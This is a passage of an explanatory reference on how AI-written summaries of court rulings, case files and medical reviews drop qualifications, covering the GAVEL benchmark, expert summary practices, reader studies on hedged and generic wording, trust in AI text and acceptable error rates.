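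Several of the listed failures are lost qualifications. One is partial support, where the source supports only a narrower claim than the answer makes. Another is presenting a dissent, a dictum or a trial court's ruling as controlling law. An answer can still report a dissent's argument if it labels it as an argument and does not hide the law against it.

Warrant is a stricter standard than faithfulness because it depends on law outside the document. A model could summarize *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion ruling, without a mistake, but someone who relied on the summary to advise a clinic today would be wrong because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. Omitting a later case is not a mistake if the user asked only what the document contains, but software for lawyers should probably add a warning.

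#### The pilot and the objections

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on six questions. They wrote three answers to each by hand: a standard answer that stated the rule with a real citation, a refusal, and a careful answer that gave the rule with its conditions. All 18 answers cited either real, relevant sources or none, so they would have passed ordinary citation checks. Five of the six standard answers lacked warrant. The refusals made no unsupported claims but withheld help that the law would have allowed.

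The pilot shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often models fail, because the researchers wrote the bad answers themselves. They accept this objection and propose a test on the outputs of real systems. They also say their proposal would matter less if checking warrant rarely changed which systems look best.

A more practical objection is the expert time required, which they estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a modest test with 250 questions. They reply that less time-consuming tests hide the risks, and that teams can start with a narrow area of law and let models do some of the drafting.

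Taranukhin and Shwartz would label contested legal questions "unsettled" and mark down a system that presents one side as settled. This seems like the right response to the possible objection that law is too contested for any answer key, and it resembles the distinction in medical reviews between an uncertain effect and no effect. They also argue that existing citation tests and systems that look up legal texts before answering haven't solved the problem, because a system can retrieve the right text and still claim more than it supports.

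Summaries of documents may need a lighter version of the check. When a summary covers one ruling, the checker already knows that the source exists, which court issued it and when. For each claim, the checker then has to record only whether the ruling supports all of it or just a narrower version, and whether the claim comes from a majority, a plurality, a concurrence, a dissent or a dictum.

This check, like an entailment check, would still miss some omissions. In the heating case, "Landlords are liable for tenants' hotel costs" would fail because the ruling supports only a narrower claim, but "The tenant won the appeal" would pass even though it omits the dissent and the trial still to come.

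### Dissents, pluralities and partial reversals

No published study appears to have tested directly whether models' summaries keep dissents, plurality reasoning or partial reversals. The nearest studies cover related tasks.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) paired a court's opinion with a dissent from the same case and compared how models and people labeled the legal philosophy in each. Every model agreed with people more often when it read the two opinions together than separately. The human annotators had also read them together, which may explain the improvement. The models disagreed with people about equally often on the court's opinions and the dissents, so they showed no clear bias toward either. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that understands a dissent can still omit it from a summary.

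*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* used o1 to condense 500 divided appeals court rulings. The researchers told o1 to give the facts and the best arguments for each side, to present the sides as equally strong, and not to hint at how the majority had ruled. They used these texts to test other models' answers and did not score them as summaries. A summary for a lawyer also has to make clear which side won, and presenting the sides as equally strong would be misleading if the vote was 8 to 1.

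Other studies found that models confuse who said or did what. An expert who reviewed summaries for *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) found one that contradicted itself about whether the Supreme Court had dismissed a case. Some summaries mixed up which party had appealed, and many left out key arguments. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a program searched French rulings for passages where the court had applied a particular law without citing it. In 37 of its 66 false detections, the passage used the law's language but the court had not applied the law, often because the words came from a party's claim. Human annotators had disagreed about 28 of those 37.

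A model that attributes a party's argument to the court could also attribute a dissent's argument to it, but this is a guess. The mistakes models make about votes when answering from memory are better documented. In 2023, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling. SCOTUSblog's *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court, two years later* reports that ChatGPT has since corrected the mistake. A model given the full opinion shouldn't need to recall the votes from memory.

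A team could test this directly without much difficulty. It could collect recent rulings with dissents, pluralities or mixed outcomes, and have each model summarize all the opinions in each case. It would then check each summary against a list of the vote on each part, the main reason for the dissent, and what happened to each claim on appeal. The team should include some unanimous rulings to catch models that invent disagreement. It should also have each model summarize the majority opinion alone, to measure how much of the loss comes from leaving the other opinions out of the input.

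### How courts use summaries

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in late 2025. According to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 112 replied. More than 60% of them had used AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

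Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that among judges who use AI, 30% use it most often for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Fewer than 5% use it to inform or make decisions. Legal research and document review could both involve summaries, but the survey does not show how many judges read AI summaries of rulings.

Courts in Quebec limited judges' use of AI in 2026, after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision contained references to fake cases. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026), judges may use AI under the guidelines to revise or translate their own writing and to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to analyze facts or do legal reasoning. Using AI to summarize a precedent could be permitted or prohibited, because a summary helps a judge find information,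 but deciding which facts the holding depends on is legal reasoning.

The clearest examples of judges using AI summaries involve filings and testimony, not rulings. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a National Center for State Courts report on judges who adopted AI early, some of whom use it to summarize lengthy filings. In Judicature, a trial judge describes trying AI on tasks that included summarizing witness testimony. The case, a challenge to a Texas election law, involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts.

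## Testing summaries of long case files

A lawsuit of that size produces many rulings, and later ones often change earlier ones. A judge might issue an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it), an appeals court might stay it (suspend it temporarily), and the parties might then settle some of the claims. An accurate summary of the first ruling can therefore need a qualification a year later, which will be in a different document.

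In one federal case, an injunction against Idaho's abortion law was in force during three separate periods. The district court's order barred the state from punishing doctors and hospitals for abortions required by a federal law on emergency care. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) lists what happened next.

| Date | Event | Injunction in force afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | The district court issues the injunction | Yes |
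| September 28, 2023 | An appeals court stays it | No |
| October 10, 2023 | The same court agrees to rehear the matter and cancels the stay | Yes |
| January 5, 2024 | The Supreme Court stays it | No |
| June 27, 2024 | The Supreme Court decides that it should not have taken the case and lifts its stay | Yes |
| March 5, 2025 | The parties agree to end the case, which dissolves the injunction | No |

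"A federal court stopped Idaho from prosecuting doctors for emergency abortions" accurately summarizes the original order. But the injunction would not have protected a doctor who relied on that summary in February 2024 or April 2025.

### How experts summarize a lawsuit

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website about large US civil rights cases, publishes summaries by lawyers and law students. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) describes how they write them. The writer goes through the docket, which lists every document in the case, picks an average of eight important ones, and writes a summary using a checklist. A more experienced colleague then reviews it. A typical summary takes one to four hours, and someone has to update it as the case proceeds.

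Some cases have summaries of several lengths, and even these experts lose qualifications when they shorten their own work. The long summary of a discrimination case against Ford states that the case "presumably closed in 2008", based on a three-year settlement and an inactive docket. The short summary reads "This case is closed." In the long summary, Ford agreed to pay $8.55 million and to adopt a new selection process for apprentices. The one-sentence version changes the terms of the settlement by stating that Ford paid the $8.55 million to redesign the process.

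### GAVEL's cases and scoring

GAVEL compares language models' summaries with the Clearinghouse's. Each source is a collection of documents from one lawsuit, rather than a single opinion as in CaseSumm. GAVEL uses 100 cases, 20 in each of five length bands: about 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Plaintiffs filed 83 of the cases in 2025, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Twelve models summarized every case.

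The test uses a 26-item checklist that Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) developed with legal experts for *ExpertLongBench*. The items include the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought, rulings, appeals, related cases, and the terms and duration of court decrees and settlements. The models' instructions defined all 26 items.

To score a summary, a program uses a language model to extract the answer to each item from the model's summary and from the expert's, then compares the two. If an item has a single answer, the score is 1 when the answers are equivalent, 0.5 when one contains the other, and 0 when they differ. If it has several answers, the program matches them one by one and calculates an F1 score. For the summary as a whole, it pools the answers to all the items:

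precision = matching answers / all answers in the model's summary

recall = matching answers / all answers in the expert's summary

A single answer that only partly matches counts as half. Pooling gives an item with ten answers far more weight than an item with one, such as whether a court can enforce the settlement.

Partial credit can hide a serious omission. The Idaho checklist lists four developments for the item on the terms of court orders: the injunction, the Supreme Court's stay, the reinstatement and the dissolution. A summary that includes only the injunction and its dissolution has a precision of 2/2, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.67 for that item, although its readers would think the injunction had stayed in force until it was dissolved. Ruan and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an item counts towards recall only if the summary contains everything in the expert's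 answer. Under that rule, this summary would get no recall credit for the item, but neither would a summary that left out only a trivial detail. The strict rule is better for items that readers will act on, such as whether an order is still in force.

The difference in scoring also makes it hard to measure progress. In Ruan and colleagues' test on similar cases, the best of 11 older models had an F1 of 16.5 out of 100. The best model in GAVEL reached 59.1, but an unknown part of that improvement comes from partial credit.

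#### Facts outside the checklist

About 78% of the expert summaries contain facts that the checklist doesn't cover, with an average of 6.8 per summary. GAVEL scores these separately, along with how closely the model's writing style resembles the expert's. The overall score is

overall = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist F1 + r × F1 for other facts] + 0.1 × style

where r is the share of the expert summary's text that falls outside the checklist, 11% on average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with scores of 59.1, 7.3 and 71.0, the formula gives about 55.2. The published score is 55.4, because r varies from case to case.

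Dou and colleagues give "The case is closed" as an example of a fact outside the checklist. A case's status is an important qualification, since a ruling in an open case can still change. But it belongs to the part of the test with the least weight on content, and the models did very badly on that part, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest at 17.3. The models' instructions did not list case status among the items to cover, so a team that wants it should ask for it.

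#### What the human annotators checked

Four undergraduates spent 160 hours making annotations to test the scoring program. They corrected checklists that GPT-5 had extracted from 40 long expert summaries, matched answers from different summaries, picked out facts that were not on the checklist and rated writing style. Dou and colleagues compared models against these annotations and found that openly available ones scored summaries about as well as GPT-5 did.

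The annotators worked from summaries, not court documents. Their work is good evidence that the program can compare two summaries, but it doesn't show whether a claim found only in the model's summary is true.

### Omission and invention

The table gives the results for eight of the 12 models over all 100 cases. The expert summaries averaged 885 words.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average words |
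|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 712 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 61.5 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 391 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 270 |

Precision was about 10 to 29 points higher than recall for ten of the 12 models. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it.

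That is probably right, but precision here does not measure how much a model makes up, because any fact missing from the expert's summary counts against the model, even if it is true. For example, in 2025 a Palestinian woman in immigration detention asked a federal court in Texas to release her, and on June 27 a magistrate judge recommended her release. The expert summary ends on July 1, when the district judge had not yet ruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary continues to July 16, when the district judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge because the parties had raised new issues. A lawyer would need to know this, since it means the recommendation might change. Under GAVEL's rules, though, including it can only lower Gemini's score, and a summary that stopped at the recommendation would lose no points.

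So the third of Gemini's answers that didn't match is a rough upper limit on how much it invented, and the real figure could be much lower. The experts' summaries can also contain mistakes. The Idaho checklist, which annotators took from an expert summary, dates the Supreme Court's stay both to January 5, 2024, and to two days after an application in November 2023.

Many of the omissions do not matter much either. Dou and Xu note on the project's web page, *Gavel*, that many models leave out the names of people and organizations. A missing name lowers recall as much as a missing condition in a multi-answer item does.

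### The effect of length

The gap between precision and recall depends heavily on how long the model's summary is compared with the expert's.

| | 32,000-token cases | 512,000-token cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expert summaries: words | 470 | 1,339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: words | 405 | 560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: precision | 63.4 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: recall | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5: words | 960 | 840 |
| GPT-5: precision | 46.8 | 63.1 |
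| GPT-5: recall | 62.6 | 50.7 |

For the shortest cases, Gemini's summaries were almost as long as the experts', and its precision and recall were nearly equal. Five of the six proprietary models had recall at least as high as precision for these cases. For the longest cases, Gemini wrote less than half as much as the experts, and its recall fell by almost 16 points while its precision rose.

Gemini might have failed to find the missing facts, or found them and left them out to save space. The prompt included the phrase "without being too long", and GAVEL gave the experts no such instruction. Dou and colleagues found almost no correlation between summary length and overall score among the proprietary models (−0.11). But longer summaries tend to have higher recall and lower precision, so the number of omissions can change a lot while the overall score stays the same. A fairer test would limit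 the model to the expert summary's word count.

Overall scores also fell as cases got longer. The three models that can read a million tokens at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, lost between 4 and 11 points from the shortest band to the longest. GPT-5 gained about 3 points, perhaps because its summaries were twice as long as the experts' in the shortest cases.

Many other models fell further, but they received only part of the file. When a case was too long for a model, the researchers cut text from the end of every document. Judges often put their orders at the end of a ruling, so the cuts may have removed the outcomes that the summary needed to include.

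### Items that contain conditions

Most of the 26 items are not qualifications, so a summary can get full marks for the judge's name and the filing date and still mislead readers about what the court ordered. Rulings, appeals, remedies, decrees and settlements are the items most likely to contain conditions.

In an earlier version of the GAVEL paper, the five best models scored above 0.6 on the groups of items covering basic facts, legal claims and judges, about 0.4 to 0.5 on rulings and decrees, and below 0.2 on settlements and related cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three settlement items. Few cases have settlements, so these low scores depend on a small number of summaries.

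Dou and colleagues also had models fill in the checklist directly from the documents in 40 cases, without writing a summary. They tried three methods:

- GPT-4.1 read the whole file and answered one item at a time.
- Qwen3 30B-A3B, a smaller open model, read the file in chunks of 16,000 tokens and updated its answers after each chunk.
- The same Qwen3 model worked as 26 agents, one for each item, with tools for searching and reading the documents.

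The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for items that often contain conditions, with the filing date for comparison. The expert summary was again the standard.

| Item | Cases where the expert summary has it | GPT-4.1, whole file | Qwen3, chunks | Qwen3, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 40 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Court rulings | 39 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Remedy sought | 40 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
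| Appeals | 24 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Decree terms | 28 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Decree duration | 23 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Settlement terms | 12 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Settlement duration | 3 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

All three methods found the filing date easily but were poor at finding how long an order lasts. In the Idaho case, the agents gave no duration for any order, while the expert summary gave five. For the terms of the orders, the agents listed a stay and the final dissolution of the injunction, but left out what the injunction prohibited and that it came back into force in June 2024.

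The agents also reported that each side in the Idaho case would pay its own legal fees. GAVEL's display labels this a hallucination because the expert summary lists no settlement terms. The claim could well be true, since parties who agree to end a case often include such a term.

None of these scores measures the share of qualifications a summary keeps, because an answer can count as a match even when it drops a condition. For example, a program might treat "the court stayed the injunction" and "the court stayed the injunction until the appeal ends" as equivalent. To test for qualifications, a team could list every order in the file with its conditions, its current status and the document that last changed it, then check each of these separately. Fox and colleagues found that the list alone did little to help model judges notice omissions in medical notes. Most of the improvement came from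 requiring a verdict on each fact and combining the verdicts with a fixed rule.

### Reading a file in chunks

Dou and colleagues report that extracting items chunk by chunk raised recall by an average of 28 points over the top models' summaries. This large gain suggests that much of what the summaries omit is not especially hard to find. But extraction and summarization are different tasks, because only a summary has a length limit.

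The method also extracts too much. Across the 40 cases, the expert summaries contained information on 651 items and none on the other 389.

| Method | Left blank when the expert summary had an answer | Filled in when the expert summary had none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole file | 49 of 651 (8%) | 107 of 389 (28%) |
| Qwen3, chunks | 15 of 651 (2%) | 188 of 389 (48%) |
| Qwen3, agents | 39 of 651 (6%) | 102 of 389 (26%) |

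Some of the extra answers must be facts that the expert left out, but others look like mistakes. When Qwen3 read the case files in chunks, it listed reports by court-appointed monitors in 29 cases where the expert summary had none. Only two of the 40 expert summaries name a monitor.

Reading in chunks poses a particular risk for qualifications. The model may record an injunction in one chunk and have to correct that answer many chunks later, when it reaches the ruling that reverses the injunction. Dou and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to persist from chunk to chunk. The method is therefore better for listing possible qualifications than for deciding which still apply. The researchers suggest extracting a checklist and writing the summary from it, but have not tested this.

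### A checklist for medical reviews

To test whether the agents would work outside law, Dou and colleagues wrote a 29-item checklist for medical reviews. It contains many more qualifications than the legal checklist. Eight items cover the quality of the evidence, including the stated level of certainty, the reasons for downgrading it, and gaps in the research. Others cover the population, the time frame of the outcomes, missing evidence, and the people or settings to which the findings apply.

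The researchers used it to test extraction, not summaries. Models filled in the checklist from a review, and a program compared their answers with those in the review's plain-language summary. The agents performed best and used at least 77% fewer tokens than the other methods. We can't tell from this whether a model would keep the certainty ratings when writing a summary.

Human-written summaries can also be a poor standard for scoring models. In the study by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, human-written plain-language summaries often gave too little information about the limits of the evidence. A model scored against such a summary loses points if it correctly extracts a reason for low certainty that the summary omits. A team that uses this checklist should take the correct answers from the review itself and record a separate certainty rating for each outcome.

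### Later models

There appear to be no published GAVEL scores for models newer than the original 12, which all date from 2025 or earlier. The nearest recent results are for other kinds of legal work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tests whether agents can complete legal tasks using documents, spreadsheets and presentations. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with a pass rate of 27.08%, but an agent could fail these tasks for many reasons besides losing a qualification.

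*Parthenon Law* (2026) has more direct evidence about length. GPT-5.4-mini passed fewer legal tasks as the source documents got longer, and giving it a stored summary of each document made the results slightly worse on average. The largest drops were on tasks that involved finding, comparing or checking individual facts, because the model relied on the summaries instead of using them to find the right passage in the documents. A summary of a long case file should therefore cite the document and page for each order, so that the reader or another model can check the conditions in the original.

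## Judging how much a lost qualification matters to the reader

The share of qualifications a summary keeps counts every loss equally. To judge how serious a loss is, a reviewer can ask whether a reader who relied on the summary would choose differently from one who read the source. The reviewer has to specify the reader and the decision, write down the likely choice after reading each text, and, if the choices differ, estimate how much harm the mistake would do.

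The scale below is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it. Most of the examples come from findings and rulings described earlier.

| Level | Effect on the reader | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Makes the same choice | A coffee drinker reads that coffee "does not" increase certain extra heartbeats, where the study reported that it "did not" | An importer learns that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but not that the vote was 6 to 3 |
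| Moderate | Chooses differently, at a small or reversible cost | A parent reads that probiotics decrease diarrhoea, without the "may", and buys some for a child on antibiotics | A tenant reads that landlords owe hotel costs when the heating fails, sends no written notice, and has to pay for a night |
| Severe | Chooses differently, and the harm is serious or hard to undo | A doctor reads that a drug makes no difference to falls, when the evidence was very uncertain, and prescribes it to a frail patient | In February 2024, an Idaho doctor relies on the injunction about emergency abortions, unaware that the Supreme Court had stayed it |

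As with essential entries, the grade depends on the reader. Omitting the dulaglutide trial's result for body mass index may not affect a doctor treating high blood sugar, but it could mislead a family hoping the drug will help a teenager lose weight. When a summary is likely to have several kinds of reader, the reviewer should grade the loss for the kind it could hurt most.

These grades are guesses about behavior, but a team can check them by randomly giving people either the source or the summary and comparing their choices. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) cites two trials that came close to this. When a health message didn't mention the quality of the evidence, people tended to assume it was high. When the message described it as low, they trusted the message less, thought the treatment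 less effective and were less likely to adopt it. Omitting a certainty rating can therefore be at least a moderate loss.

### How experts, laypeople and models read the same sentence

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how broadly 192 laypeople, 240 experts and two language models interpret scientific conclusions. The experts had graduate or professional degrees, 136 of them in psychology, 65 in biomedicine and 39 in other fields. Of the laypeople, 93% had a bachelor's degree and the rest had less education, so the study is weak evidence about readers without a bachelor's degree. The researchers ran each model, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times and treated every run as a participant.

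The survey contained 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, half about psychology and half about biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version, and each participant saw only one of the three. One generic version was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." The past-tense versions reported what happened in the study. The hedged versions added "the study suggests that" or, for a third of the conclusions, "might".

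Participants rated every conclusion for scope, credibility and impact on five-point scales. Scope ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Credibility was how believable the conclusion seemed, and impact was how likely the participant was to read more about the finding, share it or use it. The table shows how the average rating changed when one of the other versions replaced a generic. The averages include the models' ratings.

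| Version | Scope | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

All six changes were statistically significant, but only the changes in scope were larger than about a seventh of a point. Keeping a qualification therefore leads readers to interpret a finding more narrowly, with very little loss of credibility or interest.

The next table compares each group's ratings with those of laypeople. Asterisks mark differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

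| Group | Scope | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32* | −0.22* | −0.17* |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48* | −0.24* | −0.17 |
| Other scientists | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Other experts | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25* | +1.05* | +0.55* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53* | +0.69* | +0.42* |

Biomedical researchers rated scope about half a point lower than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated it about half a point higher. The largest gap was in credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated a full point higher than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues treat a model's ratings only as a stable pattern in its output, not as beliefs. They think the pattern may help explain why models write so many generics, but they did not ask the models to summarize anything.

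Peters and colleagues present these figures as differences in how the groups rated generics. The figures are probably averages over all three versions, because a separate analysis that combined the versions produced almost the same numbers. If so, the published results imply a gap in scope between psychologists and laypeople of only about 0.10 for generics, but 0.59 for the past tense. Between biomedical researchers and laypeople, the gaps would be about 0.37 and 0.60. Lay readers would then differ most from experts on the past-tense sentences, which are supposed to be safe. Peters and colleagues also warn that the past tense may not stop laypeople from overgeneralizing. A summary for the public should state who took part instead of relying on a past-tense verb such as "reduced" to convey it.

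The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who answered, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% the past tense and 6% the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, while DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" in 56%.

People preferred "suggests" even though hedged conclusions scored lower on credibility. Peters and colleagues point to the "might" versions, which many participants found too vague, but two-thirds of the hedged conclusions used "suggests". A simpler explanation is that people want a single study to sound less than certain, and the hedge made it sound that way.

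### Why an accurate sentence can mislead

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" gives no quantity, so readers have to supply one. The sentence is accurate shorthand for a cardiologist, who knows roughly which patients the trials enrolled and that the benefit is an average. A healthy 30-year-old may take it to mean that statins would noticeably help anyone, which the trials did not show.

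Peters and colleagues considered two explanations for experts' narrower readings. Experts might mentally add the missing limits, in which case they should rate generic and qualified sentences about the same. Or they might notice how broad a generic sentence is and distrust it, in which case wording should affect them more than it affects laypeople. The results fit the second explanation better. Changing a generic sentence to the past tense lowered psychologists' scope ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more.

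Experts outside psychology and biomedicine did not differ significantly from laypeople, so an engineer with a doctorate may read a medical summary much as the public does. But the study had only 39 people in those two groups and could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants saw each sentence without an article around it, and they rated it instead of acting on it. Some may have rated how broad the sentence sounded rather than how far they thought the finding applied. The study is good evidence that readers differ, but it can't show how many of them would make a bad decision.

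A qualification missing from a legal summary probably misleads lay readers more than experts. A lawyer who reads "the court upheld the ban" knows that someone might still challenge it on other grounds, but a shop owner may conclude that no one can. A summary that passes a test with expert readers therefore needs a test with lay readers before it goes to the public.

### Trust in text written by models

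Lost qualifications would matter less if readers recognized model-written text and treated it with caution. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM or Human?* with 69 readers who knew machine learning. For each of 150 papers from before ChatGPT's release, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write one new abstract from the full paper and another by editing the original abstract. About half of the readers knew the source of each abstract, and the rest had to guess.

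Readers guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, or 36%, about what chance would produce. They identified only 3 of the 33 abstracts that the model had written alone.

When readers saw all three versions together, they preferred the edited one 45% of the time and each of the others 27 to 28% of the time. But this preference came from readers who knew the authorship. They picked the edited version 55% of the time, while no version had a significant lead among readers who did not know. Readers may have liked the idea of an edited abstract as much as the text itself.

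Akpinar and colleagues also conclude that disclosure increases trust, even in abstracts written entirely by a model. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in edited abstracts was 0.28 without disclosure and 0.83 with it. For human-written abstracts, the averages were 0.38 and 0.78. The averages for abstracts written by the model alone barely differed, at 0.51 and 0.54. The researchers did not check whether any version had lost a qualification, so the ratings can't show whether readers trusted the abstracts that deserved it.

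In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) found similarly small effects among 366 policymakers, researchers and other readers in 11 countries. These readers rated blog posts about food research slightly lower when ChatGPT-4 had written them, and truthfully disclosing who wrote the posts mostly removed the difference. Both effects could have been due to chance. Neither authorship nor disclosure changed how likely readers said they were to engage with the research.

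People are much warier of AI when a survey asks about it in the abstract. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 43.4% of 1,010 respondents said they would have some or a lot of trust in a clinical trial document written by AI alone, compared with 74.7% for AI with human review and 85.6% for human authors. That caution is of little use to readers who can't tell which of these ways their document was written.

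Seeing the source helps some readers more than others. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 901 people saw hospital discharge instructions beside a version by GPT-4o. Some versions were accurate, and others had critical details altered in three places. Participants trusted the accurate versions more, but the difference was smaller among those who habitually relied on AI. Putting key passages in bold did not help.

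A bad summary can affect what people remember of an event they saw. In an experiment described in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an account of it. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 83.6% of those who read an accurate account recalled a key detail correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The experiment tested invented details about a video, not missing qualifications, so it is only indirect evidence that readers could forget a qualification they once knew after reading a summary that omits it.

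### When hedges hide a clear result

Needless hedges can also change a reader's choice. Suppose a summary states that compression stockings "may possibly help to reduce some symptomless clots in certain travelers", although the trials gave good evidence of a large reduction. A traveler who would have worn the stockings might leave them at home, so the hedge would be a moderate or severe error.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted statements from an AI system. When the researchers added hedges only to wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. In another version, the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 13 of the 42 hedged statements were correct. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. The sample is small, but the large drop suggests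 that misplaced hedges lead people to reject true statements.

Well-placed hedges can improve understanding. Holst and colleagues ran two randomized trials, in the United States and Norway, using summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The table shows how many readers understood how uncertain the benefit was.

| Wording of the uncertainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
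| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that readers would recognize that not enough was known (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). A summary can therefore keep the reviewers' "may" exactly and still leave most readers with the wrong idea. For the public, "we can't be sure that this works, because the study was small" is probably better than "may", although nearly two-thirds of the American readers misunderstood even the plain version.

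The effect on trust depends on the kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a commentary on earlier research, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) conclude that writers can often admit a study's limits without losing trust. In one experiment, "sort of" made a worse impression than no hedge, but "may" did not, and the difference appeared only among people with weaker scientific reasoning. A numerical range sometimes causes less distrust than a sentence announcing "some uncertainty". Reports that experts or studies disagree are more likely to reduce trust, which is a problem for anyone summarizing a split decision or conflicting trials.

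A reader who trusts a finding less after learning that it is weak has understood the summary, so lower trust is not always bad. Gretton and Mastroianni also describe an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines in which trust in a government representative fell after the vaccines proved less effective than first stated. It fell less among people whose first message had mentioned the uncertainty.

### Acceptable rates of loss

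A team should set a separate limit for each level of severity. Minor losses need a limit only if they make the summaries annoying or hard to check. For severe losses, the limit depends on how many summaries people will use and how often they will act without opening the source:

highest acceptable rate = severe errors tolerated per year / (summaries per year × share acted on unchecked)

The table applies this to three made-up services. Each service produces 10,000 summaries a year, each for one reader, and tolerates one severe error a year that someone acts on. The last column uses the standard approximation that if a test of n independent summaries finds no severe losses, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

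| Use | Share acted on unchecked | Highest acceptable rate | Summaries to test, with no severe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which papers or rulings to read in full | 1% | 1% | 300 |
| Answering questions from doctors or lawyers | 20% | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Advising patients or clients directly | 80% | 0.0125% | 24,000 |

A model may be good enough for choosing what to read but far from good enough for giving advice. Few teams can score 6,000 summaries by hand, so they usually won't be able to show that a model is safe on its own for the second and third uses.

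Having a person check each summary helps only to the extent that the checker catches severe losses. If the checker catches 90% of them, the acceptable rate for the second use rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, and a flawless test of 600 summaries would be enough. In the study of AI-drafted messages that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of errors. If the checker catches a third of severe losses, the acceptable rate rises only to 0.075%, and the team would still have to test 4,000 summaries.

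## Training models to keep scope and uncertainty

Checking summaries takes a lot of work and misses many lost qualifications, so a model that rarely omits them would be better. Some researchers suspect that one common kind of training makes models omit more of them. If they are right, a different kind might reduce the problem.

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. The first stage, next-word prediction, produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case good responses to requests. The third stage is preference training. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to give scores that predict these choices:

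chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its responses score higher.

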